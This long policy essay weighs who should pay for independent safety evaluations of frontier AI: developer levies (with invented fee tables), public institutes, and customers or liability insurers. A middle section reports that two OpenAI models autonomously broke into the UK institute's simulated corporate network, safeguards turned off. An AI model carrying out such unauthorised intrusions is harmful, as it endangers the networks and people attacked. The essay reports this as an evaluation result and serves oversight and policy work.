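A government has to decide what to base the levy on, and the choice can greatly change how much each developer pays. In the invented example below, five developers, A to E, have to fund a budget of $60 million. The government charges them according to either their annual revenue or the computing power they used to train models, measured here in arbitrary units. Developers with revenue below $500 million and fewer than two units of training compute are exempt, and all others pay at least $3 million.

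| Developer (invented) | Revenue | Training compute | Levy by revenue | Levy by compute | Change if compute replaces revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | 20 units | $30 million | $12 million | −$18 million |
| B | $24 billion | 40 units | $18 million | $24 million | +$6 million |
| C | $12 billion | 10 units | $9 million | $6 million | −$3 million |
| D | $1 billion | 30 units | $3 million | $18 million | +$15 million |
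| E | $0.2 billion | 1 unit | Exempt | Exempt | None |
| Total levy | | | $60 million | $60 million | |

On the revenue basis, D's proportional share would be about $0.8 million, so the floor raises it to $3 million. A, B and C split the other $57 million. Their combined revenue is $76 billion, so they pay $0.75 million per billion of revenue. On the compute basis, the four paying developers used 100 units between them, so they pay $0.6 million per unit, and the floor makes no difference.

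A and C would pay more if the levy were based on revenue, and B and D would pay more if it were based on compute. The choice matters most to D, which trains very large models but has few customers so far. Charging by compute instead of revenue would multiply its bill by six, to 1.8 per cent of its revenue. D could fairly complain that this favours established companies. B could reply that D's models may be as dangerous as B's and need as much testing.

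Compute is probably a better guide than revenue to how much testing a developer needs, but it is harder to measure. Brundage and colleagues point out that early rules counted the computing power used in pre-training, the first and once dominant stage of building a language model. Later training by trial and error, and the computing a model uses while it answers, have since grown in importance. A levy that counted only pre-training would reward developers for shifting computing to these other uses. Revenue appears in audited accounts, but a company such as Google would have to separate its AI revenue from its advertising revenue.

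The exemption matters because a floor takes the largest share of revenue from the smallest firms. Without it, E would owe $3 million, or 1.5 per cent of its revenue, which is twenty times A's rate on the revenue basis. But firms exempt from paying should still be subject to evaluation. If E trained a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens, the fund could still pay to test it.

Pooling also weakens the argument that charging developers discourages dangerous models. Suppose D's next model needs an extra $5 million of work. If fees were based on revenue, A, B and C would pay all of it, because D would still owe only its minimum fee. If fees were based on compute, D would pay $1.5 million. Kalkar and colleagues would instead set fees partly by expected workload, based on factors such as how many model families a developer has, how much they change and how complex the evaluation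 is. D would then pay for much more of the work it causes, but it would also have a reason to describe a major update as a minor one.

### Assigning the evaluators

The Assessment Fund would choose from assessors that met its conditions, such as a record of skilled attacks on AI systems and strong internal security. It would replace each developer's assessor after a set period, as British rules require for the auditors of listed companies. Garcia and Siegel Singh propose that the clearinghouse act as a neutral intermediary and match accredited auditors to audits.

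Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators bid for the work by submitting an evaluation plan. The plan would state the question, the exact version of the system, the methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. A team bidding to test a model's knowledge of virology, for example, would say in advance which tasks it would set and what access it needed. The fund administrator would reject bids that fell short on technical quality, security, expertise or staffing, then compare prices among the rest. If several bidders qualified, it would rotate the work among them or hold a competition that did not favour incumbents. An independently selected committee, with fixed terms and recusal rules, would oversee the awards.

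The winning plan then sets the terms of the work. The evaluator is paid in stages, such as after collecting the data, delivering evidence that others can inspect and submitting the final assessment. To be paid, it must use people certified in the subject and follow its plan, or document and justify any change. The administrator doesn't need to see the findings to approve payment. Evaluators can't earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Paying more for failures might encourage them to pad a report with trivial ones.

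Writing the plan down first makes it harder for a developer to narrow the work once it starts going badly, and for an evaluator to report only the tests that came out as it hoped. But frontier models often surprise the people testing them, and the Hugging Face investigators had to ask for more data several times. Kalkar and colleagues allow exploratory work if the report separates it from the planned tests, but the oversight body would have to review any changes to the scope or budget. That review could be very slow during an incident.

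### What developers can contest, and what follows a bad report

Koivula and Tlaie give the industry a voice in the Assessment Fund's governance but include no procedure for contesting an assignment or rule for publishing an unfavorable report. They worry more about developers interfering with assessors, who could report interference through a protected channel. The fund would sanction companies that retaliated, but it is voluntary, and a company that can leave has little to fear from it. The clearinghouse's four main recommendations cover oversight, accreditation, funding and assignment, but not appeals or publication.

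Under the compulsory fund, a developer could challenge an assignment by documenting a conflict of interest or a gap in the evaluator's qualifications, but could not name a replacement. If the developer objected to a request for information, it would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. An evaluator that still couldn't get the information it needed could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a developer could not pass by withholding records.

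After a bad report, the developer could fix the problem, dispute the finding or both. The evaluator would retest any fix and check that it hadn't caused new problems. A panel of other IVOs, paid from the protected reserve, would review technical disputes, and anything unresolved would stay on the record. The report would not block a release by itself. The oversight body would receive the full report and decide what to do, as would the relevant regulator or court if the developer had to take corrective action.

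Protecting confidential information would mean giving the public only a statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations. Outsiders couldn't compare the conclusion with the evidence, so they would have to trust the oversight body to notice a lenient report.

### Competition law, absent developers, delay and expertise

Competition lawyers may object to rivals pooling money to buy a service together. The developers could use the fund to hold down evaluators' pay, exchange commercial secrets or shut out an evaluator they disliked. To address this, Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run the fund, as the Meridian Institute initially did for the AI Safety Fund. This helps, but the non-profit would also need to keep developers away from decisions about who qualifies. Kalkar and colleagues would let developers comment on a call for bids but not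 vote on the award. Making the levy compulsory also helps, because a charge imposed by statute is not an agreement between competitors.

A levy is harder to collect from foreign developers, because a government can't easily bill a company with no business in its territory. It can charge any company that sells there, wherever the company is based, but this may miss developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A Chinese company could release such a model for free and owe nothing, while its American rivals paid the levy. The handicap would be small in the invented example, where A's $30 million is less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue.

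The fund could also test models whose developers hadn't paid. Evaluators can download open-weight models without permission and buy access to many closed ones, but they would not see training records or unreleased versions. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release, and they noted that data and national security laws in both China and the United States could obstruct it. The paying developers might resent funding tests of a competitor's model, but they would have even less reason to pay for them on their own.

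Delay is a more serious objection to the bidding system. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers release a new model about every two months. If bids, security checks and challenges took six weeks, the evaluator would have about two weeks before the next model arrived. The assigning body could avoid much of this delay by approving evaluators in advance and assigning them to a developer for, say, two years instead of to a single model. The Assessment Fund's rotation would allow that. An evaluator on a long assignment might grow friendly with the developer's staff, but the developer couldn't reward it by extending the assignment.

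Approving evaluators in advance also takes time. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the institutions their design needs, including the fund administrator and the bodies that would certify evaluators, either don't exist yet or have no mandate for this work. A government that passed a levy now might have to rely on developer fees or the British model for a year or more while it set up these institutions.

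The last objection is that an assigning body may know less than the developer about which experts are needed to evaluate a model. Kalkar and colleagues would approve each IVO only for particular kinds of work and rotate assignments only among those qualified for the evaluation. Several specialists could bid together if one organisation took responsibility for the result. The developer would still have to share its own test results, or the assigning body might not know that the evaluation needed, for example, a virologist.

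Rotation also requires more than one qualified candidate. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, including those in government institutes. For some risks, the assigning body might have to choose the organisation the developer would have hired. Even then, the evaluator could write a harsh report without risking its fee or its next assignment.

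## The case for public funding

A levy stops developers from choosing their evaluators, but all the money still comes from them. With public funding, taxpayers pay instead, and a government either tests models with its own staff or hires outsiders. Britain, the United States and the European Union already fund some evaluation this way. Britain's testing team is very capable, but it still needs developers' permission to test unreleased models.

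### Why taxpayers should pay

Published safety findings are a public good, which people are tempted to use without helping to fund. Taxes avoid this problem because nobody can opt out. Most countries fund weather forecasts and the tracking of infectious diseases this way. A government can then give the results away. The AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the UK government, releases many of its testing tools for free, including a software framework called Inspect, so other evaluators don't have to build their own.

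The public also bears much of the harm. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Public vs Private Bodies* that AI developers may impose severe and unpredictable harm on people who never agreed to it, which is a standard reason for governments to intervene. Governments can also be victims. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in November that there was evidence AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). People who depend on that ministry for their pensions have no contract with an AI developer and no practical way to buy a safety test.

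A government tester also has no clients to lose, and Stein and colleagues add that it faces public scrutiny. The UK institute has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. A commercial evaluator that said this would be criticising its whole market. Still, a general warning is easier to publish than a harsh report on one company's model, which a government may not welcome if it wants AI companies to invest in its country.

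Finally, some tests require secret information. To judge whether a model could help someone attack a power station, an evaluator may need to know about unfixed weaknesses in the station's control systems. Intelligence agencies and government laboratories have some of this information. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, the UK's AI Security Institute builds on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, and its criminal misuse team works with the Home Office. Private evaluators can also get security clearance, so secrecy is a better reason for the government to control who runs a test than for its own staff to run it. Secrecy also weakens the public-good argument, because the public can't use findings that the government keeps secret.

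### What Britain, the United States and the EU have now

Britain set up its institute in 2023. By mid-2026, it had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. It had studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute. If that money covers three years, it will raise the institute's annual budget by about 60 per cent.

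Developers voluntarily let the institute test models before release, but the institute is not a regulator and can't block a release if it finds a problem.

The American equivalent, part of the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) when the Trump administration reorganised it. In May 2026, CAISI announced expanded testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, points out that these agreements are voluntary and that the centre describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She accepts that its security tests may be rigorous but doesn't consider them independent of industry, even leaving aside the White House's influence over the centre.

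Hatheway also objects that the centre concentrates on national security risks such as hacking and biological weapons. She wants a network of research institutes at universities and non-profits to test for a wider range of problems, including threats to privacy and to the reliability of public information. The institutes would have their own computing and stable funding from governments and philanthropists.

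The EU has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough or if it suspects a systemic risk. It can require access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

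The Act also provides for a scientific panel, which can alert the AI Office to a model that seems dangerous. Stan reports that the EU appointed 60 independent experts to the panel in June 2026. The Commission can choose evaluators from the panel, so it doesn't have to employ a specialist in every risk. It also pays outside organizations for help, including METR.

### Government staff, contractors and grants

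A government can pay for an evaluation without carrying it out. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between evaluations that a government develops itself, those it develops with a contractor and those that outsiders develop with a grant. The UK institute uses all three approaches. Its grants total more than £15 million, including a £5 million fund that offers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

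Government staff can hold security clearances and apply what they learn in one test to the next. A contractor can supply rare skills faster than a government can hire them, while the government still decides what to test. But a contractor may have other clients or hope for more government work. Stein and colleagues note that many auditors appointed by governments have conflicts of interest, for example because they also do consulting.

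Researchers with grants usually have more freedom to choose their questions and publish the answers. They are also the least likely to see an unreleased model, because a grant doesn't oblige any developer to work with them. A government that wants them to test more than public products would also have to arrange access.

### A public test of OpenAI's newest models

In December 2026, the UK institute published its hardest hacking test so far, Zero Energy, which simulates the internal network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

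The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the Zero Energy simulation without human help. The institute's earlier simulations included a weak point for models to find. Zero Energy had none, so a model had to discover its own way in, plan an attack with many steps and recover when a step failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, but typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

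The two successful models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, something the institute had not seen before in its simulations. The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders, and it was smaller than most companies' networks. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, though it didn't give them any passwords. The institute had turned off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with either model. The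 institute still regards the results as a lower limit on what the models can do.

The test is good evidence that a public body can do technically demanding work. It also suggests that staff cost far more than computing. If the average run cost about as much as the median, all 23 successful runs together used less than $7,000 of computing. A team of five people on £100,000 a year each would cost about £200,000 for the five months it took to build the network. The institute plans to spread that cost by testing other developers' models on the same network. But it had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer, and it now needs a harder test to distinguish between the strongest models.

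The test provides less evidence about the institute's independence, because OpenAI had already agreed to it and the findings matched the company's own rating. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, OpenAI published its system card on 17 November, and the institute's results came out two weeks later. If the institute had thought OpenAI was underestimating the danger, it could have warned the company and the government, but it could not have stopped the launch.

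### Which tests a government should do itself

Governments cannot test everything, so they have to decide what to leave to others. To guide that decision, Stein and colleagues studied nine existing auditing systems, mostly American, in industries such as aviation, nuclear power, medical devices and telecommunications. They treat developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence as separate parts of an audit, since different organisations can do each one. They then propose making the decision in three steps.

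Choosing an auditor starts with judging how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if the potential harm to outsiders is severe, the risk is poorly understood, the company's claims are expensive to check or the work involves sensitive information. The next step is to ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the audit efficiently, or could acquire them. A large number of audits is a reason to use private firms, as long as the audits don't require sensitive information. Critical audits go to a public body or to experts it appoints, while private firms can do more of the rest under public supervision.

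The table applies these questions to two tests of the same model.

| | Biological-risk test | Routine reliability test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find out whether the model, with safeguards off, could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus | Put thousands of standard questions to the public version and count the wrong answers |
| Possible harm to outsiders | Very high | Usually low for each error |
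| Understanding of the risk | Poor | Good |
| Cost of checking | High, with virologists and perhaps a trial with volunteers | Low, because software does most of it |
| Sensitivity of information | High, because a full report could help an attacker | Low |
| Number of tests | Few | Many, because each new version needs one |
| Suitable evaluator | Government staff or experts the government appoints | A private evaluator under public supervision |

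For the biological test, the government might hire virologists from a specialist organization such as SecureBio to help collect evidence, but government officials would judge the results and decide how much to publish. The developer would have to provide a version of the model without safeguards. For the reliability test, even an evaluator chosen by the developer might be acceptable, because the risks are familiar and anyone could repeat the standard procedure. The government could accredit the evaluators and keep some questions secret so that developers couldn't train their models on the answers.

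The case for public funding can depend on how people use a model. If hospitals relied on one to calculate drug doses, a wrong answer could kill someone, and the government would have more reason to run the reliability test itself.

The framework's main weakness is that it is based on how industries divide the work now, which may not be how they should. Stein and colleagues say that they did not measure whether any of the nine systems was effective. A public body can be formally responsible for an audit while the company does most of the checking. In aviation, one of their examples of heavy government involvement, the American regulator delegated much of the safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

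Stein and colleagues also estimate that a public body auditing frontier AI in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU would need hundreds of staff. They took the number of public auditors in other industries and scaled it to the size of the American AI industry, then about $25 billion a year. Scaling from medical devices gives 100 to 200 people, from aviation 600 to 900, and from nuclear cybersecurity 1,250 to 2,000. They call these estimates rough, and the range is too wide to plan a budget with, but the UK institute's technical staff of just over 100 is near the bottom of it.

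### Subsidy, budgets, hiring and access

The most obvious objection to public funding is that taxpayers would be subsidising some of the world's richest companies. A developer would learn about its own product at public expense, and would still pay nothing if its next model were more dangerous and needed more testing. The usual reply is that the public is buying the findings for itself, much as it pays for police investigations of rich suspects. The cost is also modest, since the UK institute's £66 million a year is about £1 per resident.

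That reply justifies some public spending, but it isn't a reason for developers to pay nothing. Stein and colleagues recommend combining public budgets with industry fees. A levy on developers could fund a government tester as easily as a private one. The government would then choose and run the tests, and developers would pay part of the bill.

Taxes stop free riding only within a country. British taxpayers paid the institute to test an American company's models, and anyone in the world can read the results, so each government is tempted to let another one pay. Governments could share the work, for example with one specialising in biology and another in hacking, but they might not share their secret findings.

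Publicly funded bodies can still receive support from developers. The October announcement that increased the institute's funding also included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will detect and monitor biological threats, so it won't be evaluating those companies. But if the institute accepted support on that scale, it would have much the same conflict of interest as an evaluator paid by a developer.

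Another objection is that public budgets are tiny compared with developers' budgets. Anthropic plans to invest more than twice the institute's mid-2026 budget in outside evaluation alone. But an evaluator doesn't need to match what a developer spends on building a model, and the Zero Energy runs were cheap. Money matters more for work that takes a lot of people, such as trials with volunteers or months spent inside a company.

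Hiring is probably the harder problem. Hatheway writes that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector, which pays more than universities can, and civil-service pay scales put governments at a similar disadvantage. The UK institute has nonetheless recruited people from OpenAI and Google, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

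A shortage of evaluators could prevent other governments from repeating one institute's success. A single public body of the size Stein and colleagues recommend could employ most of the few hundred people who now evaluate frontier AI full-time. The United States and the EU could not both build one soon without training many new people. Governments can use contracts to get around civil-service pay limits. Stein and colleagues also suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts whom a government can call on quickly, but it would draw on the same few hundred people.

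The last objection is that a government often can't test a model without the developer's consent. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, praised the UK institute's technical ability but criticised its reliance on voluntary cooperation. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the group called for a regulator that could compel access, set conditions for releasing a model and intervene when testing revealed harm. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in August but did not rule out legislation.

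Supporters of public funding can reply that a government, unlike a donor or an insurer, can change the law if developers refuse outside testing, as the EU already has. Compulsion would be most useful against a developer that wanted no such testing at all, but it may be slower than voluntary access when a developer is willing. The UK institute received GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and could test it without safeguards. If a regulator had needed a formal order to get the same version, and OpenAI had contested the order, the test might not have started until after the launch.

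## The case for customers or insurers paying

Supporters of "buyer pays" arrangements want evaluators to work for customers or insurers, who lose if an evaluation is wrong in either direction. A bank that trusts a model with its depositors' accounts could lose millions if the evaluator misses a weakness, while a government institute that missed the same weakness would keep its budget. If a finding is too harsh, a customer gives up a useful product and an insurer gives up a safe client.

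In one version of this proposal, businesses that use AI pay for evaluations or insist on seeing them before buying. In the other, developers must carry liability insurance, which compensates people they harm, and the insurer pays for an evaluation to help it set the premium.

### Evaluations for business customers

A group of banks could subscribe to an evaluator that compares models, much as investors once paid for credit ratings. The developer could not punish a harsh report by ending the contract, and an evaluator that flattered developers would lose its subscribers. But each bank would be tempted to wait for the others to pay.

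Customers can spend less by requiring an evaluation during procurement and buying from someone else if the supplier can't produce one. The supplier then usually hires and pays the evaluator, so the developer still funds the work, but for a more demanding reader. According to Desai, executives need to know who did the evaluation, whether the evaluators had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. Otherwise, executives may mistake a narrow test for a general endorsement.

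Governments are large customers too. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write auditing requirements into their contracts for frontier AI, with the strictest terms for uses such as health and defence. A defence ministry could probably get access to a model when a small business could not.

The best-developed product for business customers is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). This start-up wants underwriters, who decide what an insurer will cover and at what price, to certify AI companies and pay if something goes wrong. Its co-founder and chief executive, Rune Kvist, joined Anthropic as an early product hire in 2022, according to Upstarts Media. Customers are concerned about failures such as an agent setting off the wrong process in another system, according to Schellman, which audits companies against the standard.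 AIUC updates the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation to audit against it.

AIUC now has a joint offering with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Desai reports that the offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established examination of how a service company protects its systems and data, and includes quarterly retesting of the agents. Regular retesting is better than a single test at purchase because a supplier may change the underlying model several times a year.

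The businesses involved have overlapping interests. In May 2026, Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors, announced that its agents had earned AIUC-1 certification. Its press release quoted Desai, Schellman's chief executive, praising the rigour of the testing. Fieldguide also sells software that supports AIUC-1 audits. AIUC itself accredits the auditors, but it has one good reason to keep the standard strict, because it would have to pay claims on any bad agents it insured.

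AIUC-1 helps a company decide whether to let an AI agent handle refunds. It is not designed to test whether the agent's underlying model could help someone make a pathogen, and the company has little reason to pay for that test.

### Weil's argument for using insurers

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes the fullest case for insurers paying. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) starts with the familiar objection to developer fees. This objection also applies to most plans for independent verification organisations (IVOs), because the developer would select and pay the IVO.

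The usual reply is that a government can revoke the licence of an IVO that passes everyone. Weil objects that officials would need the expertise to second-guess the IVO's technical judgements. Governments lack that expertise, which is largely why they want private verifiers.

Weil proposes that the law require developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would then have a financial reason to assess risk accurately, because they would lose money on claims if they charged too little and lose the client if they charged too much. An insurer could hire the same specialists as an independent verification organization (IVO), or pay an independent evaluator, which would then answer to a client with money at stake. It could also keep monitoring the developer and make coverage conditional on the developer fixing problems.

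The government would set the minimum amount of coverage and check that insurers could pay claims. Weil says neither task requires officials to judge which models are safe. This is a little optimistic, because officials can't choose a sensible minimum without some idea of how much damage a model could do.

Brundage and colleagues also think insurers are natural clients for auditors, because insurers profit from measuring risk accurately. Brundage's many co-authors include Weil and two people from AIUC, so this support is not entirely independent.

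Insurance can also make a developer less careful because someone else will pay for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. An insurer can, for example, inspect the developer's safeguards or make it pay part of each claim. Trout works at AIUC, though the company did not fund the research.

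Insurers have a mixed record on safety in other industries. Trout cites insurers that have paid for safety research and enforced private safety codes, but also insurers that have underpriced risks to win market share or encouraged clients to treat safety as box-ticking. Underpricing is a particular danger with rare disasters because an insurer can collect premiums for years before discovering that they were too low.

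### The history of Underwriters Laboratories

Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which certifies the safety of electrical goods and many other products, because manufacturers pay for its tests and people still trust its mark. Weil thinks UL's history supports insurance instead. UL began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers. Electricity was new and dangerous, and the insurers had to pay when buildings burned down. In Weil's account, UL earned its authority while it worked for them.

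Weil argues that manufacturers can pay for product safety tests today because the person who buys a product is usually the person it might hurt. Buyers want safe products, so manufacturers want a mark that buyers trust. But much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who neither built nor bought the model, so customers' demand for safety will be too weak.

Buyers' concern for their own safety only partly explains the UL system, which also protects neighbours and tenants. A faulty heater can burn down a block of flats, and a landlord may choose the wiring in a tenant's home.

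Building codes probably help explain why manufacturer-paid safety certification is acceptable for other products. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes how private bodies draft American fire and building codes. One of them is the National Fire Protection Association, which fire insurers founded in 1896. State and local governments almost always adopt the codes, and insurers consider how strictly each community enforces them. A manufacturer therefore has to satisfy inspectors and insurers as well as shoppers. Letting AI developers pay for their own evaluations might be acceptable too if someone with similar power could reject a worthless certificate, but no inspector can yet keep a frontier model off the market for lacking a certificate.

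Fire insurance also differs from Weil's proposal in that it pays the owner of a burned building whether or not anyone can prove that a product caused the fire. The closest equivalent in AI is an insurer that covers possible victims, such as companies worried about cyberattacks. Such an insurer has a strong interest in knowing what models can do, but it can't demand access because it has no contract with the developer.

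Weil's other example, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is closer to that arrangement. American car insurers jointly fund the institute, which rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, who had no part in buying them. Cyber insurers could fund public tests of AI models in the same way. The institute can test any car on sale, but evaluators often need access to a model before its release.

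### When an evaluation pays for itself

An insurer will pay for an evaluation if it expects to save more on claims than the evaluation costs. In a hypothetical example, an insurer covers a developer for a year against a cyberattack by the developer's own AI agents. An attack would do $200 million of damage. The chance of one is 2 per cent if the developer's safeguards are sound and 6 per cent if they have a serious flaw. One developer in four has the flaw, and the insurer can't tell which.

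The average chance of an attack is 3 per cent, so the insurer expects to pay $6 million in claims. It adds $1 million for its costs and profit and charges $7 million. A sound developer, whose expected claims are only $4 million, may look for another insurer, while a flawed one, whose expected claims are $12 million, will want to stay.

Now suppose the insurer can buy an evaluation for $400,000, about what METR estimated it used in AI credits alone during the Hugging Face inquiry. The evaluation always finds the flaw, and the insurer won't provide coverage until the developer fixes it. The chance of an attack falls to 2 per cent and expected claims to $4 million. The insurer could cut the premium to $5.4 million, evaluation included, and make the same profit as before.

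The evaluation is worth buying if:

fall in the chance of a claim × the most the insurer would have to pay > cost of the evaluation

If a $400,000 evaluation lowers the chance of a payout by one percentage point, it pays for itself only when the insurer stands to lose more than $40 million. The table shows the effect of a cap on the insurer's payout.

| Most the insurer would pay | Expected claims without evaluation | Expected claims after evaluation and repair | Saving on claims | Gain or loss after paying for the evaluation |
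|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $6 million | $4 million | $2 million | +$1.6 million |
| $50 million | $1.5 million | $1 million | $500,000 | +$100,000 |
| $40 million | $1.2 million | $800,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| $25 million | $750,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 | −$150,000 |

With a cap of $25 million, the insurer would skip the evaluation, even though it would still prevent $2 million of expected damage. Who bears the damage above the cap depends on where the cap comes from. If it is a limit in the policy, the developer must pay the rest and may want the evaluation to protect itself. If a law caps the developer's liability at $25 million, the rest falls on the victims, who can't order an evaluation.

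The example makes an optimistic assumption about how many flaws evaluators find. If they found only half, the chance of a claim would fall by half a percentage point and the insurer would need to have $80 million at stake. According to CSIS, specialist AI policies currently pay at most $25 million to $50 million per client.

### What insurers are doing now

Most insurers that have acted on AI have tried to avoid the risk. CSIS reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed to exclude AI from their policies in 2026. It also cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of the requests they received. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* names AIG, Great American and WR Berkley among the insurers that sought to limit their liability. Mosaic considered the technology too much of a "black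 box". Lucas (2026) warns in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that the exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most clients haven't checked their coverage.

These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. Frontier developers can buy some insurance, but not nearly enough. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of coverage. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has warned investors that losses from a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

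A few insurers have done the opposite. CFC added explicit AI coverage to seven types of policy in June 2026, and Beazley's underwriters ask clients how they manage AI before covering them. Munich Re has come closest to the arrangement Weil wants by evaluating an AI tool that screens mortgage applications and then insuring its performance. But that tool makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, so its error rate is much easier to estimate than how often a frontier model will cause a disaster.

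Insurers may also prefer something cheaper than an evaluation, such as a questionnaire. According to CSIS, underwriters' questionnaires strongly influenced what companies did about security in cyber insurance, but the market took about 20 years to mature and insurers never developed a reliable way to verify clients' answers. If AI insurers follow the same path, they will rely mostly on questionnaires and pay for few independent evaluations.

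### Strangers and very large disasters

Having customers pay for evaluations does little to protect people who aren't customers. A company choosing an AI agent wants to know whether the agent will damage its own business, and it has much less reason to pay to protect a stranger's network. Liability insurance protects these people better, because the insurer must pay anyone the developer is legally required to compensate. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI's insurer would have had a reason to check how well OpenAI had isolated its agents.

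An insurer's reason to pay for evaluation depends on liability law. If a victim can't prove which model caused the damage, or has to prove that the developer was careless and can't, the insurer pays nothing. Trout concludes that insurance would work best if developers were liable without proof of fault.

Some disasters are also too large for any insurer. Trout puts the upper limit of commercial coverage for a single company at about $20 billion. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and accepts that no private capital could cover an AI disaster on that scale.

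A cap on payouts weakens an insurer's incentive to fund safety evaluations. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and a $400,000 evaluation would halve that chance. The evaluation would prevent $50 million of expected damage a year. But an insurer whose policy paid at most $200 million would save only $10,000 a year in expected claims, so it wouldn't pay for the evaluation.

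Weil replies that many of the same precautions, such as better protection against theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of agents, would both reduce ordinary claims and make a catastrophe less likely. This is persuasive for agents that escape control but less so for biological weapons, because a developer could have excellent containment and still sell a model that gives dangerous advice about viruses.

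Several proposals would put more money behind the largest losses:

- Every frontier developer could owe a share of any catastrophe that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that this would give developers a reason to monitor one another.
- Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring losses and federal support for the most extreme ones.
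- The government could insure the extreme losses itself and charge developers for the risk. Trout (2024) suggests a fee for each training run, based on computing power, which could help pay for safety research.

Federal support would help victims, but it wouldn't give private insurers any more reason to investigate losses the government would cover. Weil therefore wants continued public oversight of the most extreme risks. Insurers would also have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones.

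### Pricing without past losses

Insurers normally base premiums on past claims, but frontier AI has produced few. Cyber insurers began with a similar problem. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that many companies kept attacks secret, so early policies mostly covered data breaches, which state laws required companies to report. Attackers also kept changing their methods, so even good records went out of date.

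Weil points out that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before there was any history of losses. Insurers can base a premium on what they can observe, such as a model's evaluation results and how widely the developer has released it, and charge more when there is little evidence. A developer could then lower its premium by giving evaluators access.

But insurers also rely on having many clients. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of an insurer that charges £100 for flood policies, each with a 10 per cent chance of a £600 claim. With ten policies, the insurer has about a 26 per cent chance of losing money, because two or more claims would exceed its income. With 100 policies, it would take 17 or more claims, and the chance falls to about 2 per cent. There are too few frontier developers for an insurer to spread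 its risk this way, so it would have to hold more capital in reserve and charge more to make up for it.

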